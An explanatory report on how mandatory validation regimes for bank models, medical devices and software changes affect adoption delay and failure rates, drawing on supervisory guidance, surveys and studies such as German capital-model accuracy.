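# Mandatory validation and technology adoption in regulated firms: the evidence on delay and on failure rates

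## What validation regimes require, and how their effects can be measured

A validation regime is a rule or supervisory expectation that someone independent will check a product, model or change before it is used, and often again afterwards. Such regimes cover heart valves, banks' loan-pricing formulas and updates to payment systems. The check before first use or first sale is called the pre-deployment review, or gate. Gates catch defects and also delay good products, and their supporters and critics disagree about the size of each effect. Measuring these effects starts with what each regime requires, because a refusal in a bank means something different from a refusal by a medical regulator.

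Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and work out how much capital to hold. Regulators call the danger of losses from wrong or misused models "model risk". The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, rests on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These validators are normally bank staff from outside the team that built the model, with no stake in whether it passes. They review the developers' documentation, data, assumptions and test results, and run tests of their own. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) applies the 2011 text to the banks that agency supervises. Under it, a model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or run under very tight constraints, until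 the bank has resolved them. The US agencies replaced the 2011 text in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, validation "generally" precedes first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can start early with extra controls. None of this guidance is law, and the agencies wrote that departing from the revised version will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The revision excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of both.

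In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices, and its refusals have the force of law. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, which include life-supporting ones, need premarket approval (PMA). Their makers must submit laboratory studies and clinical data, and may not sell a device that does not meet the requirements, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. FDA staff check that the file is complete, then examine the science and the manufacturer's quality system, and an advisory committee makes a recommendation before the agency decides, according to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*. Most Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, go through a less demanding process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market.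 The maker may sell the device only after receiving the FDA's clearance letter, according to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. A later modification that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, a form of revalidation, and the maker must judge whether a modification meets that threshold. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify devices.

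Software in regulated firms keeps changing after launch, so validation applies to every change. Traditionally the reviewer is a change advisory board, a group outside the development team, or a senior manager. DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, traces this practice partly to a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. In many firms the process is only internal policy. Financial firms in the European Union, however, are bound by the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which shares the acronym DORA but is unrelated to the research programme. They must test and approve systems before use and after maintenance, and keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request and make it. They must also document each change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome, and have a plan for reversing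 it. They may make emergency changes first and approve them afterwards. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, which Aquilina wrote as a supervisor at Malta's financial regulator, gives the official rationale that well-tested and well-documented changes make incidents less likely.

### Review time and adoption delay

Review time is the time between submission and decision. Adoption delay is how much later a technology comes into use than it would have without the review. People often quote review time as if it were adoption delay, but the two can differ greatly.

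Review time can overstate or understate how long validation delays adoption. Suppose a bank finishes a credit model on 1 March and its validators approve it on 1 June. The review time is three months, but if the computer system that will run the model is not ready until 1 May, the review delays the launch by only one month. If the system is not ready until July, the review causes no delay, because a review delays a launch only while nothing else is holding it up. An emergency software change that is approved after the fact also has a review time but no adoption delay. Review time understates the delay when a firm runs a clinical trial only because the FDA requires one, since the trial takes place before the review starts.

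The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 "FDA Days", which the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* defines as calendar days minus any days on hold while the agency waits for additional information. The maker has up to 180 days to reply, so a submission can meet the 90-day goal and still take 270 days from start to finish.

Insurance coverage can delay adoption after a regulator has authorised a product. In *Time From Authorization by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Sexton, Perl and colleagues (2023) examined how long Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, took to cover 281 of the most novel devices and diagnostics that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019. A payment route already existed for 107, and Medicare did not pay directly for another 110. Of the remaining 64, which needed new coverage, only 28 had even nominal coverage by the end of 2022, and the estimated median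 wait was 5.7 years after FDA authorisation. After five years, about 68% of large manufacturers' devices had coverage, against 19% for firms with fewer than 200 employees.

For those 64 devices, a month cut from FDA review reaches patients as a month's earlier access only if the coverage process also starts a month sooner and takes no longer. For the 107 with a payment route in place, FDA review is much more likely to be what delays the launch. In January 2021, Medicare published a rule to close this gap by giving FDA-designated breakthrough devices immediate coverage for up to four years. It repealed the rule before it took effect, partly because of missing evidence on Medicare's own patients, according to *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*. A study that measures only FDA review time will miss the effect of the insurer's separate review.

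### The two errors of a gate

Reviewers can let a bad product through (a wrongful pass), or they can stop, delay or deter a good one (a wrongful stop). Statisticians call such errors Type I and Type II, but papers on regulation use these labels inconsistently. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) uses Type I for approving a bad product, while *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) uses it for failing to approve a good one.

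Carpenter and Ting's example of a wrongful pass is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed double the rate of heart attacks and strokes. In a controversial memorandum, an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over about five years to the drug. The FDA's critics often cite beta-blockers, heart drugs that came late to the United States, as an example of wrongful stops. The physician William Wardell estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting add that he did not use a rigorous statistical method, and that they knew of no conclusive attempt to replicate his estimate.

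That gap in the quality of evidence is typical, because someone killed by a drug is an identifiable victim, with a medical record and relatives who may sue, while someone who dies for lack of a drug looks like any other victim of the disease. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from a free-market foundation, calls these latter deaths the "invisible graveyard". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, also from critics of the agency, adds that the mistake of approving a product corrects itself, unlike the mistake of blocking one. This seems right in most cases, since a product in use generates reports of any harm, while a product that nobody uses generates no data.

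Blame also pushes regulators toward caution. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give each death a drug causes a weight w relative to each life it saves. A regulator with w = 1.5 would be indifferent about a drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10%, since 0.15 equals 1.5 × 0.10. With w = 1, the same drug saves a net five lives per hundred patients. They favour w = 1 and treat anything higher as a bias. Others may think an agency bears more responsibility for harm it has licensed, and measurement can't settle that disagreement. Carpenter and Ting note that disease advocacy groups push the other way by lobbying for faster approval. Applying any w requires a count of wrongful stops, which is mostly missing.

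Wrongful stops are hard to measure partly because many happen before any reviewer opens a file. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. At each stage it can pay for another experiment, submit the product or drop it, and it chooses based on how it expects the regulator to respond. The regulator deters the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. A low rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a validation requirement has no effect, because firms may have dropped products before submitting them, and some of those products may have been good.

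### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows which quantities matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any industry. A gate pays if

q × s × L > T × v + C

where q is the share of candidates that are defective, s the share of those that review catches, L the loss from one defect in use, T the adoption delay in months, v the value lost per month of delay, and C the cost of the review itself. The left side is the loss that review prevents per candidate, and the right side is what review costs.

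If q = 5%, s = 50%, L = $40 million, v = $0.2 million and C = $0.3 million, the gain per candidate is 0.05 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $1.0 million. With a three-month delay, the cost is $0.6 million plus $0.3 million, or $0.9 million, so the gate just pays for itself. With a six-month delay, the cost is $1.5 million, which exceeds the gain. The break-even delay is three and a half months.

Whether the gate is worthwhile depends heavily on the delay, T. At three months, it is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of candidates are defective; at six months, the rate must exceed 7.5%. Few datasets on rare failures can distinguish those two rates. T is the delay in adoption, not the length of the review. If the review takes six months but the firm would have needed three of them anyway to train staff or finish a factory, T is three months and the 4.5% threshold applies.

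The rule counts the cost of delaying good products but not the cost of losing them. Suppose the gate also rejects one sound candidate in a hundred, and that each would have earned $0.2 million a month for five years, or $12 million. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.01 × $12 million, about $0.11 million per candidate, which is more than the $0.1 million margin of the three-month gate. The rule also omits a benefit of the gate, since developers who know that a review is coming may fix defects before they submit, and s does not include this effect. If most of the loss from a defect falls on patients or customers, a firm that counts only its own losses will set L too low and skip reviews that would benefit society as a whole. This is the main economic argument for making a gate mandatory.

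In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo used data on the US burden of disease to find the drug-trial threshold that minimises the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual threshold accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that does not work. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had almost no existing therapy, they found a best threshold of 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was below 2.5%. A single fixed standard can therefore be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, depending on what patients stand to lose by waiting.

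### Why simple comparisons mislead

All of this requires numbers for q, s and T, and the obvious ways of getting them go wrong.

The worst problem is that risky products get stricter review. Suppose high-risk devices would fail 6% of the time without review and 4% with it, while low-risk devices fail 2% of the time with almost no review. Someone who compares the groups will find twice as many failures under the strict regime and may conclude that review does harm, although it has cut failures among high-risk devices by a third. Comparisons of review times can mislead in a similar way. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a study by the economist Olson of 381 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, in which drugs with long review times had fewer adverse reactions. This could mean that slow review catches more problems, or that the drugs reviewed quickly were riskier to begin with. Novel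 drugs had more of the serious reactions, and the FDA gives drugs that offer major advances a faster track.

Failures are also recorded unevenly. The FDIC warned banks that the people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, so errors that favor a trading desk can go unnoticed for longer than errors that hurt it. A bank with good validators may well record more model errors than a careless bank. With drugs and devices, a rise in injury reports may mean only that more people are using the product, so the count has to be divided by use, and data on use are often hard to get. A few bad products can also drive up the average. The drugs Olson studied averaged 308 reported adverse reactions each in their first two years, but most commonly a drug had 80 or fewer serious ones.

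Public records mostly leave out abandoned projects. When a maker does not answer the FDA's request for additional information within 180 days, the agency treats the 510(k) submission as withdrawn and deletes it from its review system. If a submission cannot succeed, the FDA may suggest that the company withdraw it voluntarily so that its contents stay confidential, according to a guide by the device industry's trade association, AdvaMed (2021). The FDA adds cleared devices to a public database every week, but studies based on that database miss withdrawn submissions and products that firms dropped before submission. The sample used by Sexton and colleagues has the same limit, since it begins with devices that had already won authorisation.

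When records are inadequate, researchers use surveys, but the people who know most have an interest in the answer. A much-quoted 2010 survey by Makower and co-authors put the average cost of bringing a Class II device through the 510(k) route at $24 million. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, points out that this figure comes from 204 mostly early-stage firms reporting their own costs. Small companies that would like lighter review have no reason to understate those costs. Such answers may still be right. Sexton and colleagues, Makower among them, mention a survey of investors and manufacturers that put the average wait for national Medicare coverage at 4.7 years, and their own count from records gave a median of 5.7 years. The two figures measure different milestones, so the comparison is loose, but the survey figure does not look inflated.

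### Difference-in-differences

Randomly assigning products to strict or light review would be the cleanest test, but regulators are reluctant to do it. The usual substitute is difference-in-differences. A researcher measures outcomes before and after a rule change, both in a group the change affects and in a similar group it doesn't, then subtracts the second group's change from the first's. Suppose the FDA drops review for one type of device, and injuries from it rise from 100 to 130 a year, while injuries from comparable devices whose review has not changed rise from 100 to 120. Of the 30 additional injuries, 20 would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of dropping review is 10 more injuries a year.

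This comparison assumes that, without the rule change, outcomes would have moved in parallel at the firms it covered and the firms it did not. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand and look for reasons why the regulator picked one and not the other.

Rogers studies FDA decisions over several decades that moved some established device types into a lower risk class and left others where they were. The study compares the reclassified types with several control groups, including types with similar starting characteristics and types that the FDA reclassified later, and finds no sign that their trends differed before reclassification. Rogers relies on changes that the FDA made on its own initiative because, when manufacturers had petitioned for the change, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement and the long-run effects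 were more than twice as large, presumably because firms petition when they have something ready to sell. For many moves from Class II to Class I, the agency used a cutoff based on past adverse-event reports and did not disclose it beforehand, so firms could hardly have aimed for it. This design limits the results to established device types, so they provide little evidence about radically new ones.

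Researchers have had fewer ways to measure the effects of validation on bank models and software changes. According to the OCC, the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance in June 2017, six years after the Federal Reserve and the OCC. In principle, FDIC-supervised banks could serve as a comparison group for those six years, but they tend to be small, and the FDIC did not expect the guidance to matter for most banks with under $1 billion in assets. In software, firms largely choose their own approval process, and DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after outages. A team with a high failure rate may therefore have a heavy approval board because of its failures.

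## How long banks take to validate models, and whether this slowed new ones

US banks validated their models under SR 11-7 from April 2011 to April 2026. Consultants and trade associations surveyed banks about their validation practices, and a lobby group for large banks blamed the guidance for delays of up to nine months. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of the guidance's causal effect on adoption. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who work in model risk, and it covers review time rather than adoption delay.

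### The steps of SR 11-7

A bank first decides whether a tool counts as a model. The guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which the FDIC later adopted, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. A tool that runs on expert judgement also counts if it produces a number. A scorecard that predicts which borrowers will default is clearly a model, and a sum of branch expenses is clearly not. Many tools fall in between, such as a spreadsheet that projects next year's deposits. The later steps apply only to models, so this decision determines how much of a bank's technology must be validated.

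The bank then enters the model in an inventory, which covers models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of completed and planned validations. The Risk Management Association, or RMA (2024), surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found that banks had an average of 175 models each and the largest banks had far more.

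Banks then rate each model's risk. The agencies asked them to match the rigour of validation to that risk and let them choose the categories. Banks typically use three to five tiers. At the banks RMA surveyed, models split almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk. The high-risk models mostly estimate future loan losses, manage the balance between assets and liabilities, or detect money laundering.

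Before a bank first uses a model, independent validators run their own tests. They compare the approach with alternatives, vary inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, and compare forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers did not use, which bankers call back-testing. Back-testing is harder for a model that forecasts defaults over several years, because the outcomes of the forecasts it makes in use are not known until long after launch. Validators must therefore rely on the model's design and on historical data.

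Under the 2011 text, banks could already use a new model that they lacked the data to validate properly, provided that they told senior management and added other controls. Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions, with deadlines for finishing the validation.

After launch, the bank monitors the model, including how often staff override its output, and reviews it at least once a year. A review can just confirm earlier work, whereas a validation repeats the full examination. More than 90% of RMA's respondents reviewed their highest-risk models annually. Half validated those models every two years, a quarter as often as yearly, and a quarter less often than every two years. Just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk models every five. A material change to a model required validation before the bank used the new version.

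### How non-binding guidance came to bind

The guidance was not law, but banks took a risk by departing from it because examiners used it. The Federal Reserve sent its 2011 letter to the head of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank and meant the guidance for supervisors as well as banks. The OCC added a booklet on model risk to its examiners' handbook. An examiner who thinks a bank's validation is weak can require management to fix it, and unresolved findings can lower the bank's confidential rating, which can delay acquisitions.

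The agencies also asked banks to have internal auditors check that validations happened on time and to write the guidance into their policies, which meant that an employee who skipped a validation was breaking the bank's own rules.

A clarification that the OCC issued in 2025 suggests how far the guidance had hardened. It told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2011 text had called only for an annual review, but presumably some banks or examiners had read it as requiring annual validation. The American Bankers Association also told the White House that banks were "subject to" the guidance, and cited it as an example of the supervision, examination and enforcement that banks already face (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

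How often examiners held up a model is unknown because examinations are confidential. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), a lobby group that has long wanted to curb examiners, complained in *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024) that the system operates in secret and that the public has no sense of its scope. BPI is right about the secrecy, which also prevents outsiders from checking its claims about delay.

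### Validation times

The most detailed durations come from McKinsey's *Model risk management 2.0 evolves to address continued uncertainty of risk-related events*, which draws on the firm's survey and roundtables with US and European banks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives the average number of weeks per validation. Banks do a first validation before they use a model and periodic validations afterward.

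| Risk tier | US, first | US, periodic | Europe, first | Europe, periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (highest) | 12 | 7 | 20 | 11 |
| Tier 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| Tier 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

In McKinsey's figures, US banks took a month on average to validate a low-risk model and under three months for a high-risk one, which is not obviously alarming. These averages include time spent waiting for a free validator or for the model's developers to answer questions. McKinsey advises banks on speeding up validation, so it benefits if they think their process is slow, but these are ordinary operating figures that a validation team would know.

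European banks took longer at every tier for first validations, although SR 11-7 did not apply to their European business. This weakens the simple claim that the American guidance makes validation slow. It does not rule out an effect, because European supervisors have their own rules, especially for models that set capital requirements, and the two groups of banks may hold different kinds of models.

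The same staff carry out first and periodic validations. A bank with RMA's average of 175 models, split evenly among three tiers validated every two, three and five years respectively, would have to complete about 60 periodic validations a year. At McKinsey's US durations, about seven of them would be under way at any time, even with no new models. If a bank does not hire enough validators to handle this work, new models will have to wait.

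### From idea to use

Validation is one stage of a much longer process. McKinsey surveyed model-risk executives at 27 North American banks in 2022 for *Scaling analytics across financial services*, which reported that a model could take 15 to 18 months to get from idea to use. It divided the process into preparing the idea, getting the data, building the model, validating and approving it, testing it in the bank's systems, and monitoring it, and found delays at all six stages. Developers waited for access to data, lawyers and compliance staff joined late, and teams built models in one computing environment and ran them in another.

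McKinsey did not break down the 15 to 18 months by stage, but its earlier figures for validation times allow an estimate. If a bank skipped the twelve-week validation of a high-risk model and changed nothing else, it would shorten the process by 15% to 18%. For a low-risk model, which takes four weeks to validate, the process would be about 5% or 6% shorter. These shares are only approximate because the two surveys covered different banks in different years.

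The true effect could be smaller than review times suggest, because validators can start on the early parts of a model while developers finish the rest. McKinsey calls this staged validation and found that banks used it inconsistently. The effect could also be larger, because SR 11-7 creates work before validation starts. Developers must document a model thoroughly enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, and McKinsey listed slow, manual documentation among the problems of the development stage. Review times leave out the delay from this work, just as FDA review times leave out the time spent on clinical trials. McKinsey also reported that long timelines led banks to abandon more projects, and averages of validation times exclude those projects.

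Banks kept adding models. In the pandemic-era survey, US banks reported model inventories up to 25% larger than in 2019, and McKinsey later put the growth since 2021 at about 31%. Validation is therefore unlikely to have stopped modelling, although part of the growth came from mergers and from banks counting more tools as models. The figures do not show how many more models banks would have built under lighter rules.

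### What banks name as the obstacle

When RMA asked what stood in the way of expanding validation, 69% of respondents named cost, 56% talent and 19% technology. ProSight (2026), which continues the RMA survey, got almost the same answers two years later, with 69% naming cost and 55% talent. In the earlier survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 staff validating models and said they were 18 short of the ideal number, a gap of about 14%. Respondents in both surveys were largely people who run or oversee model-risk teams, so they may overstate the need for more staff.

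If a shortage of validators is the main constraint, a bank can shorten its queue by spending more, so part of the delay reflects its own budget. Automation may also shorten it. *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, by McKinsey, which sells such automation, draws on a recent survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. Applied to the 12-week US average, that would save about four to six weeks, or 5% to 9% of the route from idea to use. About 80% of the surveyed banks expected to have more models to validate in the following year, so some of the time saved would go to the extra models.

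Vendors also cause delays that a bank cannot fix by hiring. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents thought that vendors explained the inner workings of their models very well, and 84% said they asked for more information when the documentation fell short. In three years, 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over model-risk failings.

Unclear supervisory expectations come up more in lobbying and roundtables than in survey results. Participants in McKinsey's roundtable were unsure how supervisors wanted them to govern tools that fall just outside the definition of a model. A bank in that position may validate a tool unnecessarily in case an examiner disagrees that it is not a model, though nobody has counted how often this happens.

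### The nine-month claim and the dispute over repeal

PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reports that BPI told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025 that applying the 2011 guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months. BPI wanted regulators to narrow the guidance to exclude productivity assistants, natural-language search and cybersecurity monitoring, and to spare low-risk models burdensome independent validation. It argued that slow approval is itself risky because criminals already use AI for identity fraud and impersonation.

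Nine months is more than three times McKinsey's US average for the riskiest models. Both figures could be right, because "up to" gives the worst case and new kinds of AI are harder to check than a credit scorecard. A validator can compare a default forecast with actual defaults, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and many questions have no single correct answer. However, the nine-month figure comes from BPI, which was seeking to have the guidance cut back, and PYMNTS did not report an average, the number of banks or how BPI measured the delay.

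BPI's complaint also doesn't match the text of SR 11-7 well. Although BPI described the guidance as a framework for deterministic models used in capital and liquidity calculations, the agencies listed credit underwriting first among the uses of models and defined models broadly enough to cover all kinds of statistical methods. But they limited the term to tools with quantitative output, so on a plain reading an assistant that drafts emails was never a model. If banks or examiners put such assistants through full validation, the delay came from how they applied the guidance, and a short clarification might have removed it.

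Many AI tools were never validated. In RMA's 2024 survey, only 44% of respondents said they always validated their AI and machine-learning tools, and 12% said they never did. In ProSight's survey, the share of banks that kept AI systems in a separate inventory from their other models rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Of the 2026 respondents, 42% never validated the systems in that inventory and 38% did so only sometimes. ProSight finished its survey before SR 26-2 appeared, so banks were already moving AI out of the validation process under the old guidance. Nine-month waits cannot have been typical of banks in general, though they may have been common at some of BPI's large members.

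BPI had called for outright repeal in April 2025, but many of the people who ran validation inside banks disagreed. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'* that senior model-risk executives wanted consistent supervision and auditing of models. These executives had a stake in the guidance, which gave their departments authority and budgets. But they also saw how validation worked every day, and their opposition shows that BPI did not speak for everyone at its member banks. The American Bankers Association took a middle position, asking the agencies to update the guidance after a public comment period.

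### What a delay may cost

Delaying a new model costs a bank the improvement it would have brought over the old one. In a hypothetical example, a card lender has $10 billion in balances and loses 4% of them, or $400 million, a year. A new model that cut those losses by 5% would save $20 million a year, so a 12-week wait would cost about $4.6 million. If the improvement were half as large, the wait would cost half as much. The delay from the same review can therefore be trivial for one model and expensive for another.

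McKinsey's own estimate is much bigger. It says a significant cut in time to market for AI and machine learning could raise a leading bank's return on assets by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or $200 million to $400 million a year at a bank with $100 billion in assets. US banks usually earn around 1% of assets, so this would raise a typical bank's profit by a fifth to two-fifths. McKinsey gave no calculation to support the figure, which is best read as a sales estimate. It also covers the whole process from idea to use, of which validation is a minor part.

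Some of the cost of delay falls on customers and does not show up in a bank's profits. Borrowers whom an old model wrongly rejects go without credit, or pay more for it elsewhere, until the bank adopts the better one. A researcher can estimate the monthly loss by running past loan applications through both models and comparing each model's approvals with who later repaid. The total cost also depends on how many months validation adds, and that figure is missing for US banks.

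### SR 26-2

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller banks only if they have unusually many or complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

They also narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Banks may class a model as immaterial, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it, and then do little more than identify it and watch for changes. Banks are no longer expected to review models at least once a year, and the timing now depends on the model and how often the bank changes it.

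The exception for urgent business need only modestly changes the rules on first use, because banks already had an exception when data were short. The promise that departing from the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism is a bigger change. Examiners can still act on unsafe practices, though, so the promise is unlikely to give much protection to a bank that suffers a large loss from an unvalidated model.

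Banks found the result unclear. Within months, one model-risk executive told Risk.net that everybody was "in a state of mass confusion" (*Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, 2026). Banks welcomed the freedom to concentrate on the models that matter most, but worried about later policy changes and about AI.

The guidance did not cover generative or agentic AI, and the OCC partly filled that gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, taken from a presidential executive order. The framework suggests that a bank's controls could grow stricter with the possible consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Uses with more serious possible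 consequences may call for more independent validation.

Morrison Foerster advised clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. That is formally correct, but SR 11-7 also had no legal force, and it shaped banks' behaviour because examiners worked from it. Whether the new framework has the same effect depends on what examiners ask for over the next few years.

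No published survey of validation times appears to cover the months since April 2026. ProSight's 2026 figures describe practice under the old guidance. ProSight found that about 30% of banks did not validate their lowest-risk models at all, which gives a baseline for measuring the effect of the new guidance.

### Three comparisons that nobody has run

The agencies' own decisions created three opportunities for a difference-in-differences study.

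Comparing state-chartered banks between 2011 and 2017 could help show whether SR 11-7 slowed the adoption of new models. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that join the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises those that don't. The Federal Reserve's banks came under SR 11-7 in 2011 and the FDIC's in 2017. Both groups also answer to state regulators, and many of the banks are similar in size and business. National banks would make a worse comparison group because the OCC had already published guidance on validating models in 2000. The main weakness is that banks small enough to match well tend to use few models and buy many of them from vendors, so the result would be weak evidence about the largest banks.

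The FDIC adopted the model risk guidance in June 2017 with a $1 billion asset threshold, so a researcher could test its effect by comparing FDIC-supervised banks just above and just below that size, before and after adoption. Banks above $1 billion also had to have their auditors attest to their financial controls. That requirement predates 2017, so it would not distort a comparison of banks that stayed on one side of the threshold. A bank that grew past $1 billion during the study would face both changes at once, so the researcher should exclude it.

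The $30 billion line in SR 26-2 is the most recent opportunity to test whether mandatory validation slows new models, and the most relevant to large banks. The agencies loosened the guidance for everyone, so comparing banks on either side of the line would measure the difference between lighter guidance and near-exemption, which is less than the full effect of mandatory validation. Some smaller banks also changed their practices early because of the OCC's 2025 relief for community banks. But early adjustment, a common problem in studies of this type, is probably limited among other banks because the replacement of the earlier guidance surprised the industry. A researcher could also compare tools within the same bank, since conventional machine learning remains under the guidance and generative AI does not. That comparison would be less reliable, because generative AI has changed so fast that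 banks might have sped up its approval anyway.

Each study would need the dates when a bank finished building a model, when validators approved it and when the bank first used it. Banks' quarterly financial reports cover loans and losses but not models. Their model inventories are the obvious source, because the 2011 guidance called for them to include validation dates, and the agencies could collect them from hundreds of banks through examinations. In SR 26-2, the agencies describe an inventory as common industry practice but no longer list what it should contain, so smaller banks in particular may stop recording these dates.

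## Whether review catches bad bank models

A bank that waits three months for validation benefits only if the validators find faults that would have cost it money. In the break-even rule, s is the share of defective models that review catches, and nobody appears to have measured it for banks. The closest evidence comes from the models used to set banks' capital requirements, because supervisors approve them before use and their accuracy can be checked against later defaults.

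### What validators can and cannot find

Validators are best at finding faults that are already in the code or the data. They can rebuild a model from its documentation and compare the outputs to find coding errors, trace its data back to loan files to find missing defaults, and back-test its forecasts.

Testing a model's predictions against actual defaults requires a lot of defaults. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 company loans a 0.1% chance of default within a year, and the true chance is 0.3%. The model predicts one default, and the bank will see three on average. But even a correct model would produce three or more defaults about 8% of the time, so validators who apply the usual 5% threshold could not reject this one after seeing three. If they could pool 100 such portfolios, they would see about 300 defaults where the models predicted 100, and the fault would be obvious. Defaults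 also cluster in recessions, which makes real tests weaker than this example suggests.

Validators are much less likely to catch a model that will fail because conditions change. A mortgage model built on years of rising house prices can pass every test and still fail when prices fall, because the test data come from the same years. Validators can ask how the model behaves if prices drop by a third, and they can restrict its use, but they cannot know when prices will drop.

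Validators also can't easily spot a model that its developers tuned to pass their tests. If developers try 20 worthless versions, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Validators who are shown only that version see a model that appears to work. They can ask for a record of the discarded versions, or test the model on data the developers never had. Neither precaution helps if bank staff change what they enter into the model after it has passed.

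### Approved models in Germany

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, gave banks two ways to calculate how much capital a loan needs. Under the standard approach, an unsecured company loan normally needed capital worth 8% of its value. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the requirement depended on the bank's own estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant less capital.

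Approval rules under this second approach were stricter than under SR 11-7, which left approval to the bank. German supervisors had to approve the models behind each loan portfolio before the bank could use them to calculate its capital requirements. The bank had to show that it had used the models internally for at least three years and that they measured risk well. Supervisors withheld approval for portfolios whose models did not satisfy them. After approval, the bank had to validate its models every year and correct them if their estimates did not match actual defaults.

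Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked how accurate the approved models were, using 2008 to 2012 data from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45, mostly large ones, had adopted the internal approach. Supervisors approved portfolios in stages, so these banks had loans under both approaches at the same time and estimated default probabilities for both. For loans still under the standard approach, the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

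| Loans at the 45 banks | Approved models | Still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan records | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The approved models predicted about a third fewer defaults than occurred, and their predictions were too low in all five years. A recession in Germany during this period could explain why models fitted to earlier data underestimated defaults. But the same banks' estimates for loans under the standard approach were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

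The two groups might also have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank's loan was under an approved model and the other's was not. The approved models' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year were 22% to 29% lower. Yet the banks charged these firms 1 to 2 percentage points more interest on the loans under approved models, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. The interest comparison is weaker evidence than the rest, because it covers under 1,700 records and the researchers had to infer the rates from other data.

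Approved models ranked borrowers from safe to risky better than models still waiting for approval did, as one would expect if supervisors held back the weaker ones. But capital also depends on the level of the estimates, which was too low.

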